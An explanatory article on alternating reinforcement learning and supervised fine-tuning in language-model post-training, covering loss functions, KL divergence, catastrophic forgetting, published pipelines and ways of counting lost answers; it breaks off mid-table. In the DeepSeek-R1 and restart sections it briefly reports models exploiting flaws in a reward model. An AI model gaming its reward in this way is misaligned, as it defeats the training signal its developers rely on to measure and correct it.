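# Alternating reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning in the post-training of large models

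## The two training phases, the cycle and catastrophic forgetting

Post-training turns a pretrained language model, which can continue almost any text, into one that follows instructions and solves problems reliably. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce a fixed set of responses, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own responses and a numerical reward determines which of them become more likely. Many developers alternate the two. An RL phase raises the reward, the resulting model generates responses, the good ones become SFT data, and RL starts again. Both phases change the weights that carry the model's earlier skills, so a cycle can consolidate a new skill or gradually erase an old one. Most published evidence on which happens comes from models with a few billion parameters and from one or two cycles.

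### Policies, trajectories and the two losses

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the field, treat the model as a policy, the RL term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$,

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\;\cdots\;\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}),$$

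where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. One complete output, including reasoning steps and tool calls, is a trajectory, or rollout. Since every token becomes context for the next, a small change early in a trajectory can send the rest of it somewhere quite different.

SFT minimises a cross-entropy loss over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ prompts $x^{(i)}$, each with a response $y^{(i)}$:

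$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}\big).$$

Training on this loss raises the probability of the responses in the dataset, whether or not the model would ever have written them itself.

RL maximises the expected reward of the model's own samples, and policy-gradient methods do so by following the gradient of that quantity:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right], \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

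The algorithm samples responses and raises the probability of each in proportion to its reward, which for a maths problem might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In practice, engineers replace the raw reward with an advantage, which measures how much better a response did than expected for that prompt.

The expectation has to come from somewhere. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to estimate it, typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

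$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A response's advantage is thus the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the average for that prompt's responses. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only 1 is correct, it gets about +3.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for prompts with nearly uniform results. When all the responses earn the same reward, the advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no learning signal, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) describes for tasks that are too easy or too hard. In an RL phase, the model therefore learns from problems it sometimes solves. The full GRPO objective also limits the size of each update and subtracts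 a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

The SFT and RL losses are closely related. In the general gradient formula of *DeepSeekMath*, every method multiplies the same term, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, by a coefficient, and the methods differ in that coefficient and in where the trajectories come from. For SFT the coefficient is always 1. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) points out that RL with an advantage of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones amounts to sampling from the current model and running SFT on the correct answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats SFT as a form of RL, with an implicit reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the response in the dataset and zero for everything else. If the model gives the dataset response a probability of 0.001, that response has a weight of 1,000.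 RL would hardly ever sample such a response, so SFT can teach behaviour that RL would be slow to find. SFT also pushes the model most strongly towards the dataset responses it was least likely to write.

The origin of the data therefore matters. On-policy data are responses from the model in its current state, while responses from another model or an old checkpoint are off-policy. *DeepSeekMath* compares two fine-tuning runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, both using only correct responses. One run sampled the responses from the initial model, and the other sampled them from the model as it changed during training. The two performed about equally early on, when the samples hardly differed, but the run with fresh samples did clearly better later. In a cycle, if the SFT phase continues from the RL checkpoint that produced the trajectories, the sampled trajectories are on-policy at the first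 step, apart from the effect of filtering, and become more off-policy with every update. If the phase starts from another model, they are off-policy from the beginning.

### Forward and reverse KL

Much of the argument about forgetting turns on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

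The average runs over $p$, the distribution on the left, so swapping the two changes the result. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem by algebra half the time and by trial and error the other half, and training then shifts it towards algebra. Forward KL averages over the fixed distribution, here the base model, and reverse KL averages over the samples of the model in training. With natural logarithms:

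| Trained model: algebra / trial and error | Forward: KL(base ‖ trained) | Reverse: KL(trained ‖ base) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.69 |

Forward KL grows without limit as the trained model abandons a method that the base model used. Reverse KL levels off, because the abandoned method almost never appears in the trained model's samples. If the base model used the method half the time, the limit is log 2, about 0.69. Reverse KL can be the larger of the two when the trained model adopts a method that the base model rarely used. If the base model used trial and error 1% of the time and the trained model uses it half the time, reverse KL is 1.61 and forward KL is 0.64.

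Papers use the name "forward KL" with different reference distributions, and this is a real trap. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measure it from the optimal policy $\pi^*$, the distribution that training is supposed to reach. If the RL objective includes a penalty $\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$ for leaving the initial policy $\pi_0$, that optimum has a closed form:

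$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example with two equally likely methods, a reward of 1 for algebra only and $\beta = 0.5$ put the optimum at 88% algebra; with $\beta = 0.1$ it is above 99.99%. On this account SFT, if its data come from $\pi^*$, minimises the forward divergence $\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, and RL minimises the reverse divergence $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$.

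Shenfeld and colleagues use "forward KL" differently, to mean $\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, the divergence from the base model on prompts of the new task. They find that forgetting rises with this divergence. Both papers report that SFT causes a lot of forgetting. Confusing the two meanings would suggest the opposite, because SFT minimises forward KL in the other sense.

### One cycle, step by step

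A cycle consists of one RL phase and one SFT phase on trajectories from the RL model. Pipelines differ in detail, but the usual order is this:

1. **RL.** Engineers run GRPO or a similar algorithm on prompts whose answers a program or a reward model can score, usually until performance levels off.
2. **Sampling.** They freeze the resulting checkpoint and draw several trajectories for each prompt in a large collection.
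3. **Filtering.** They keep only the trajectories that pass a check, such as a correct final answer or a set of software tests. Sampling followed by such a check is rejection sampling.
4. **Mixing.** They combine the survivors with data from elsewhere, often general instructions and writing tasks that the RL phase did not cover.
5. **SFT.** They fine-tune on the mixture, starting either from the RL checkpoint or from an earlier model.
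6. **The next RL phase.** RL resumes from the fine-tuned model, often with a wider range of prompts and rewards, and its output can feed another round.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that when the reward is either 0 or 1, rejection sampling yields the distribution closest to the sampling policy among all those that are always correct. They measure closeness by the KL divergence from the filtered distribution to the sampling policy, which for a single prompt equals the negative natural logarithm of the success rate. A prompt that the model solves 80% of the time gives a divergence of 0.22, while one that it solves once in 16 attempts gives 2.77. Fitting the filtered data therefore requires little change on prompts the model already solves reliably and much more on those it rarely solves. The proof covers only the filtered trajectories, not the data that engineers mix in at step 4 or the effect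 of SFT on prompts outside the dataset.

### Why engineers follow RL with SFT

One reason to run SFT after RL has already raised the reward is to make the model's reasoning more readable, which a reward for correct answers doesn't measure. DeepSeek-AI (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that had only RL after pretraining, sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. Engineers can filter out such trajectories and then use SFT to teach the model the style of the rest.

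SFT can also cover a broader range of tasks than RL. RL works best where a program can check the result, and no program can reliably judge whether an essay is good. An SFT dataset can include essays and dialogues as well as mathematical proofs. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives writing, role-playing and other general tasks as the purpose of the SFT phase that follows RL in DeepSeek-R1.

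The SFT phase can also restart from the base model instead of continuing from the RL checkpoint, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes it did for DeepSeek-R1. Side effects of RL that don't appear in the selected trajectories then have no obvious way into the new model. However, the new model will also lack any useful skills that the dataset doesn't represent, unless the base model already has them.

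Lastly, SFT can merge specialists. A developer can train separate models by RL, say one for mathematics and one for software, and then fine-tune a single successor on trajectories from both. Combining their rewards directly would be awkward, since scores in different tasks may not be comparable. Working on video games and mazes, Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) noted in *Progress & Compress* that imitation has an advantage here because the size of its loss does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

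All these uses are forms of what Zhao and colleagues call behavioral consolidation, the preservation and transfer of useful behaviour from one training stage or model to the next. For a cycle, this means making newly learned behaviour reliable without losing earlier skills, and retaining those skills is the difficult part.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills that results from training on something else. In a classic demonstration reported in 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a neural network on the 17 sums involving the number one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9), then on the corresponding 17 sums involving two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five passes over the new ones. Five passes later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth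 pass the network got every old sum wrong. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually.

French traces the problem to the use of one set of shared weights to store everything. Sharing weights makes such networks useful because it lets them generalise, but it also means that an update for a new task changes the weights on which old tasks depend. French also notes that some networks that appeared to have lost a task completely could relearn it very quickly, which suggests that much of the knowledge had survived in a form the test did not detect. This qualification matters for large models too, although later work showed that some forgetting is deeper.

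Forgetting seldom takes a language model's performance from 100% to zero. Zhao and colleagues use the term "support attrition" for a drop in a behaviour's probability from a non-negligible level to below some threshold. An average score can hide such losses because gains on other questions may cancel them out, so they show up only when counted sample by sample.

Freezing all of a model's weights would prevent forgetting, but it would also prevent learning. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity, because a system has to respond to new input without letting it disrupt what the system already knows. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights in proportion to each weight's importance for earlier tasks, and it can favour stability too much. Schwarz and colleagues observe that its penalties accumulate from task to task and can eventually impair the learning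 of new ones. Their variant lets the older penalties fade, because they think a model of fixed capacity must forget something to make room for new tasks and should do so gradually.

### Earlier versions of the cycle

Alternating between improvement and imitation predates its use in language models. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied it to the board game Hex under the name expert iteration. A slow "expert", a search program that simulated thousands of continuations, chose moves in a large set of positions. A fast "apprentice", a neural network, learned to imitate those choices and then guided the expert's next round of search. A search guided by such a network won 97% of its games against the same search without one. In the basic algorithm, each round of imitation began from scratch on new data. An online variant trained on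 the data from all rounds so far, mainly because expert moves took a lot of computation.

A year later, Schwarz and colleagues added explicit protection of old skills. One network learned the current task without constraint. A second network, the knowledge base, then learned to imitate the first, with a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks. They compared the two phases to day and night, and to the role of sleep in human memory. Using separate networks for learning and long-term storage is a safeguard that a language model lacks when it goes through both phases with one set of weights.

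Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) brought the loop to language-model reasoning in *STaR*. They prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to write out its reasoning on thousands of questions, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, and used the improved model to generate reasoning for the next round. To avoid overfitting, they started each round of fine-tuning from the original GPT-J. The resulting model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times as large.

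Zelikman and colleagues showed that their procedure approximates a policy gradient in which wrong answers have a reward of zero and so contribute nothing to the gradient. The filter rests on the assumption that reasoning which reaches the right answer is better reasoning. It also yields no training data from questions the model always gets wrong, and they found that progress stopped once the model solved no new ones. To address this, they gave the model the correct answer, had it write a justification, and trained it on that justification as though there had been no hint. Current cycles run a full RL phase before the filter, and GRPO can learn from failed attempts as long as at least one attempt in the group does better.

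## How published training pipelines run the cycle

Developers report broadly similar stages, which differ mainly in what happens to the weights when an RL phase ends. Some developers continue fine-tuning from the RL checkpoint. Others return to an earlier model, usually the pretrained one, and transfer the new skill only through training data. The choice affects which skills the model may lose, though developers tend to justify it in a sentence or two.

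### DeepSeek-R1: restarting from the base model

DeepSeek's pipeline has an unusually detailed public record. Its starting point is DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and the engineers went back to that model for every SFT phase. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this sequence:

1. Engineers ran GRPO on the base model for 10,400 steps, with rewards only for correct answers and the required format. This produced R1-Zero.
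2. They sampled R1-Zero's reasoning on thousands of prompts and kept the correct, readable responses. Human annotators and another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote these in a more conversational style. Fine-tuning the base model on the result gave a checkpoint called Dev1.
3. They ran RL on Dev1 with reasoning problems and added a reward for keeping to one language. This produced Dev2.
4. They sampled new trajectories from Dev2, filtered them, added general data and fine-tuned the base model again, which gave Dev3.
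5. They ran RL on Dev3 for 1,700 steps, with both reasoning and general prompts. The result was the released DeepSeek-R1.

The dataset in step 4 has 804,745 examples, about 600,000 of them reasoning trajectories. The engineers obtained these by rejection sampling and removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. DeepSeek-V3 compared answers with a reference solution when no rule could check them. Many of the other examples, such as those for writing and translation, came from DeepSeek-V3's existing SFT data, so the RL model did not generate them.

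General examples make up 22% of the dataset but only about 6% of its tokens, because the average maths example is 6,094 tokens long and the average general example is 1,420. If the loss weights every token equally, the general examples influence training much less than they would if every example had equal weight. Creating the SFT data took about 5,000 of the project's 147,000 GPU hours.

DeepSeek's own appendix states that engineers started the second SFT phase from DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained for two to three passes over the data. Secondary accounts disagree about the starting point. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the phase as continuing from the RL checkpoint. The starting point matters for interpreting the scores. Because Dev3 inherited none of Dev2's weights, whatever Dev2 had learned from RL could reach Dev3 only through the training examples.

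Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the report published in *Nature*, scored the model after every stage. A selection:

| Test | R1-Zero (RL) | Dev1 (SFT from base) | Dev2 (RL) | Dev3 (SFT from base) | R1 (RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (US maths competition) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
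| CNMO 2024 (Chinese maths olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 92.8 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |
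| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

The two restarts had opposite effects on math scores. Dev1 scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Dev3 was trained on hundreds of thousands of trajectories and scored 4 points above the model that generated them. This fits their explanation, but the datasets also differed in how they were made. People and a second model had rewritten Dev1's examples, while Dev3's came from a different RL checkpoint.

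Scores on the factual tests C-Eval and SimpleQA, by contrast, fell in both SFT phases and recovered in the RL phases that followed. RL on reasoning problems is unlikely to teach a model thousands of facts, so the fine-tuned model probably still had the knowledge in its weights but failed to use it. This resembles the quick relearning that French described in much smaller networks.

The later stages did not recover all of R1-Zero's skill. The released model scores 9 points lower than R1-Zero on CNMO and about 4 points lower on GPQA Diamond. The first restart, which discarded R1-Zero's weights and used a few thousand rewritten examples in their place, is a more likely cause than the reward for keeping to one language. That reward favours readability over correctness, but when DeepSeek's engineers tested it separately on a 7-billion-parameter model, maths scores hardly changed and coding scores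 dropped slightly.

The final RL phase improved performance on general requests the most, raising the AlpacaEval score by 25 points, compared with 6 for the SFT phase before it. Engineers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of this final phase, because longer training on them led the model to exploit flaws in the reward model.

### Qwen3: continuing from the RL checkpoint

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models as mirroring the DeepSeek recipe. That is true of the order of stages, but Qwen3's engineers kept the RL weights. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, describe four stages for the flagship models:

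1. A short SFT phase taught the format of long reasoning. The team kept both the dataset and the number of steps small, so as to leave room for improvement in RL.
2. An RL phase used GRPO on 3,995 difficult problems with checkable answers. In 170 steps, the AIME 2024 score of the largest model rose from 70.1 to 85.1.
3. A second SFT phase continued from the RL checkpoint and added a "non-thinking" mode, in which the model answers without reasoning first.
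4. A second RL phase covered more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and using tools.

In the third stage, the team generated the thinking examples by rejection sampling from the RL model itself, using the prompts from the first stage, to keep SFT from damaging the reasoning that RL had produced. These examples were therefore on-policy when SFT began. The non-thinking examples were a separate set covering code, mathematics, translation, creative writing and role-playing, among other tasks.

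Yang and colleagues then scored one model, Qwen3-32B, after the last three stages. These are some of its results in thinking mode:

| Test | After reasoning RL | After second SFT | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolUse (in-house) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| CounterFactQA (in-house; spotting false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
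| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2024 (maths competition) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

The gains are large. Yang and colleagues' precaution may have limited the losses, which are small and fall mostly on the hardest reasoning tests. Most of the loss on AIME came in the SFT phase, while slightly more than half of the loss on LiveCodeBench came in the RL phase. The researchers suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability, and they accepted the trade-off.

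The table doesn't show the cause, because the second SFT phase introduced a new mode and a large body of general data at the same time, and there is no run with only the thinking examples for comparison. The AIME drop is also small in absolute terms. The 2024 competition had 30 problems, so 1.9 points is a little over half a problem, averaged over repeated attempts.

DeepSeek's maths scores, by contrast, rose at the corresponding stage after a restart. But Dev2 was still below R1-Zero on AIME when DeepSeek's engineers sampled from it, so there was lost performance to regain. The two companies also used different models, prompts and mixtures of data. Any of these factors could account for the difference.

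### Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0: one restart between two RL stages

Tencent's engineers give a more explicit reason for restarting. Their model, which interprets images and plans actions for robots, has about 30 billion parameters and uses roughly 3 billion for each token. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes an RL stage that starts from a fine-tuned checkpoint and rewards correct answers on tasks such as locating objects, estimating distances and predicting paths. The engineers then used the resulting policy only to generate data.

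They took prompts from the large collection behind the earlier SFT stage, whose examples had contained an answer but no reasoning. For each prompt, the RL model wrote four candidate trajectories, which went through three filters:

- The final answer had to reach a threshold on the same reward that RL had used.
- A language model judged the reasoning for logic, repetition and whether its steps matched the image.
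- The selection favoured prompts on which the retained trajectories agreed, since a single correct answer might be a lucky guess.

Engineers kept about a million examples, combined them with the remaining direct-answer data, and fine-tuned the clean pretraining checkpoint, which had gone through neither the first SFT stage nor RL. They argue that continuing from the RL policy would have carried over its "narrow end-of-RL distribution". The choice of prompts served the same aim by spreading the reasoning learned in RL across the broad range of tasks in the original SFT data. A dataset built only from RL prompts would have been narrower.

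The second RL stage trained two copies of this new model, one on tasks with graded rewards, such as how close a predicted point lies to the target, and the other on tasks that are simply right or wrong. The engineers trained them separately because they found that graded rewards encouraged concise answers, while right-or-wrong rewards encouraged longer reasoning. They then merged the two models' weights.

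The finished model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, against 61.2 for the strongest competitor of similar size and 57.2 for a small model of the previous generation. These scores reflect the combined effect of the new data, architecture, rewards and restart, so the restart's contribution can't be separated out. The engineers ran the loop once and judged that sufficient, so the results also don't show whether a second or third restart would help.

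### Cycles for agents

Engineers have another reason to alternate when they train agents, which act through software over many steps. An RL trajectory may involve dozens of web pages or repeated runs of a test suite, so each update is slow and takes a lot of compute. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, presents the cycle as a way to save RL time. Engineers train an initial SFT model with RL for a set number of steps or until it stops improving. They then replace the original SFT data with the RL model's responses, train a better SFT model on them, and resume RL on harder tasks.

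This is close to the pure form of the cycle, repeated with increasing difficulty. According to the description, the new responses replace the old data, which suggests a fresh SFT run, but the starting checkpoint isn't named. The engineers found that RL on web search and software tasks also improved general tool use and command-line work. This is evidence of transfer to related skills, but it doesn't show what happened to distant ones such as creative writing.

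*GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu's next report, emphasizes new asynchronous RL algorithms meant to let the model learn continuously from long interactions, and contrasts them with the iterative self-distillation used in GLM-4.5. If the SFT phases were there mainly because RL was slow, there is less reason to use them once RL is faster.

"Cycle" can also refer to a loop within the RL phase. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean–English model with 102 billion parameters, describes SFT on successful reasoning followed by a "cyclic off-policy" RL framework called SnapPO. SnapPO generates responses, computes rewards and updates the model in separate processes, storing intermediate results. This makes it easier to add computers and combine rewards from several domains. The loop doesn't return to SFT, so it isn't a cycle in the sense used here.

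ByteDance's UI-TARS-2, which operates computers and phones through their graphical interfaces, has a longer loop that reaches back before SFT. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes three stages: continual pre-training on broad material, SFT on high-quality examples and RL on tasks with a checkable outcome. After each round, the latest RL model generates new trajectories, and a validation function $V$ gives each one a 1 or a 0. Those that pass join the SFT data for the next round:

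$$D_{\text{SFT}}^{(t+1)} = D_{\text{SFT}}^{(t)} \cup \{\,s : V(s) = 1\,\}.$$

The weaker trajectories go to continual pre-training. ByteDance's engineers reason that these still contain useful knowledge about software, and that the model can learn it in this earlier stage while the SFT data stays clean. But continual pre-training also raises the probability of any mistakes in the trajectories, so the scheme depends on later stages to correct them.

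Agent data make up a small fraction of the continual pre-training mixture and a much larger share of the SFT mixture. Both mixtures also include general data such as chat and reasoning, though the report doesn't give exact proportions. The SFT data accumulate from round to round, so examples of older skills stay in the mixture. Engineers then retrain the model on the updated stages in order, running SFT and RL more often than continual pre-training. It is unclear from the report whether each round starts from the original pretrained weights or the latest ones.

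Some SFT examples come from people working alongside the model. At each step, the current model proposes an action and its reasoning, and an annotator accepts the proposal or substitutes a better one. The examples therefore cover situations the model gets into, including those caused by its own mistakes. A recording of an expert who never makes those mistakes wouldn't show how to recover from them.

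UI-TARS-2 also combines specialists without another SFT phase. Engineers train separate RL models for web browsing, general interface tasks, games and other domains, all from the same SFT checkpoint, and take a weighted average of their parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_k \alpha_k \theta_k, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1, \quad \alpha_k \ge 0.$$

They report that, on tasks that need several skills, the merged model does almost as well as the best specialist in each domain. They judged that joint RL across all the domains would have been unstable and too expensive.

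### CUA-Master: repeated SFT, then RL once

Yu, Li and colleagues took restarting further and left RL until the end when they trained a computer-use agent in *CUA-Master* (November 2026). They began with Qwen-3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They extracted tasks from instructional videos on sites such as YouTube, recombined the individual operations into new tasks, and recorded successful attempts on virtual machines. After each SFT iteration, they analysed the model's failures to decide which data to collect next.

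Three such iterations added 63,000, 38,000 and 14,000 tasks. Each one started from the same base checkpoint and trained on all the data collected so far. Yu and colleagues say this avoids "optimization drift", the gradual movement of a model away from its starting point as updates accumulate. Each iteration therefore passes data and a diagnosis of weaknesses to the next, but no weights. Restarting also requires more computation, because the three runs covered 63,000, 101,000 and 115,000 tasks, or 279,000 in total, while a single model trained only on the new data at each iteration would have covered 115,000.

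RL came only in the last iteration, on about 12,000 tasks, after the gains from SFT had begun to level off. It added roughly 15 points on each of the two hardest benchmarks, OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam. No SFT followed that could undo what the model had learned from RL, but the RL model's discoveries also never became training data for a wider range of tasks.

Over the whole process, the score on OSWorld Verified, a standard test of computer use, rose from 54.6 to 80.2. But all the reported evaluations concern computer use, so they can't show whether the restarts protected the base model's other skills, such as mathematics or conversation.

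Yu and colleagues also compared annotators, the models that turn videos into tasks, label actions and give feedback on failed attempts. Stronger annotators produced larger gains. When the model from each iteration served as the annotator for the next, it still improved, but only to a limited extent. This suggests that cycles relying entirely on their own output may have limited gains, though the evidence is indirect because the models in that comparison had been trained with SFT, not RL.

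### What continuing and restarting can each lose

When SFT starts from the RL checkpoint, the model keeps everything RL taught it, including skills that no dataset covers, but SFT can overwrite any of them. Damage that RL did to earlier skills also remains unless the SFT data happen to repair it, and changes accumulate over several cycles. The falls in Qwen3's maths and coding scores are forgetting in the strict sense, because the same model had scored higher earlier in training.

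DeepSeek restarted from the base model to train Dev3, so Dev3's lower C-Eval score can't be the result of forgetting how to answer questions that Dev2 had got right. Either Dev3 didn't learn to answer those questions from its training examples, or the new training interfered with knowledge in the base model. More or better-chosen examples might fix the first problem, but limiting how far the weights move would help only with the second.

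Restarting removes side effects of RL, but it also means reteaching everything that earlier post-training had added, such as tone, formatting and the ability to decline harmful requests. DeepSeek reused older SFT data partly for this purpose.

Difficult skills are especially vulnerable, because the filter works against them. If a model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ attempts include at least one correct trajectory is

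$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If a model solves a prompt 10% of the time, four attempts, as in Tencent's pipeline, have a 34% chance of producing at least one usable example, and 16 attempts have an 81% chance. Keeping every correct response also yields five times as many examples from a prompt that the model solves half the time as from one it solves 10% of the time. Preferring prompts on which the trajectories agree skews the data further towards what the model already does reliably. A model that continues from RL starts SFT with its partial ability on hard prompts, whereas a restarted model may never be trained on those prompts.

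Correct trajectories also omit what the model learned from its failed attempts during RL, since they include no examples of what to avoid. A restart doesn't necessarily remove reward exploitation either. When the filter uses the same reward as the RL phase, an answer that exploited the reward in training can also pass the filter. Tencent's separate check on the reasoning might catch some of these cases.

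### Controlled comparisons

A fair test of the two options would run SFT on the same filtered dataset twice, once from an RL checkpoint and once from the base model, and measure both old and new skills. None of the results above comes from such an experiment. DeepSeek and Alibaba each report scores from successive stages of a single pipeline, which show when a skill rose or fell but not what would have happened otherwise. The accounts of GLM-4.5 and UI-TARS-2 are mainly evidence that developers consider the cycle worth running on large models.

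Yang and colleagues report one controlled comparison that bears on whether a small model needs its own RL phase. They took an 8-billion-parameter checkpoint that had already been trained on a larger model's responses and trained it further in two ways, using only maths and coding prompts. One run used RL, and the other used on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own responses and a stronger teacher model scores every token.

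| Training after the shared checkpoint | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 90.0 | 42.0 | – |
| RL | 67.6 | 90.0 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 responses is correct. RL made correct answers more frequent without increasing that chance, while distillation improved both in a tenth of the GPU time. This advantage depends on having a stronger teacher, whose training had already used a great deal of computation. Alibaba had one, and distilled the smaller Qwen3 models from larger ones instead of taking each through all four stages. A developer training its most capable model usually has no such teacher and has to rely on that model's own trajectories or on specialists trained from the same base.

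## How losses and gains are measured across a cycle

Even a well-controlled comparison can miss forgetting if it reports only average scores. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before training and 62 afterwards. That looks like a small improvement with no losses, but the individual answers might look like this:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 48 | 12 | 60 |
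| Wrong before | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The model has lost 12 questions and gained 14. Real models show the same pattern. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, compared OpenR1-Qwen-7B with the model it came from on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The score rose from 42.5% to 56.6%, but problems that the earlier model solved and the new one failed made up 9.2% of the test. The new model must therefore have gained about 23%.

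The choice of denominator matters when comparing papers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides the losses by the number of questions the old model got right, which gives 20% in the example above. Dividing by all the questions gives 12%.

### Counting changed answers and allowing for guesses

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest count so far. It defines forgetting, $F$, as the share of all questions whose answers change from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share whose answers change from wrong to right. Since most knowledge tests are multiple-choice, it then corrects for guessing.

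The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks one of $k$ options at random. If its accuracy is $a$, lucky guesses make up $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of all its answers. With four options, the model in the example made about 13 lucky guesses before training and really knew about 47 answers. Harmon and colleagues multiply the share of lucky guesses by the error rate after training and subtract the result:

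$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{(1-a_{\text{before}})(1-a_{\text{after}})}{k-1},\ 0\right).$$

They subtract the same amount from the gains. In the example it is about 5 points, which leaves 7 losses and 9 gains.

This correction is probably too small. If the model's knowledge had not changed and it guessed again on the same 53 questions, it would lose about 10 and gain about 10. The formula applies the average chance of a later wrong answer, about 40%, to each lucky guess, but a model that is still guessing among four options is wrong 75% of the time. Harmon and colleagues also tried a stricter count, which includes a question only when two runs with different random seeds agree, and found the same overall trends. The comparisons between models therefore look more reliable than any single loss of a few points.

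They examined nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 sub-benchmarks, with at least three seeds each. A selection, in percent of questions:

| Model after training | Training | Lost, overall | Gained, overall | Lost, culture | Gained, written-answer maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
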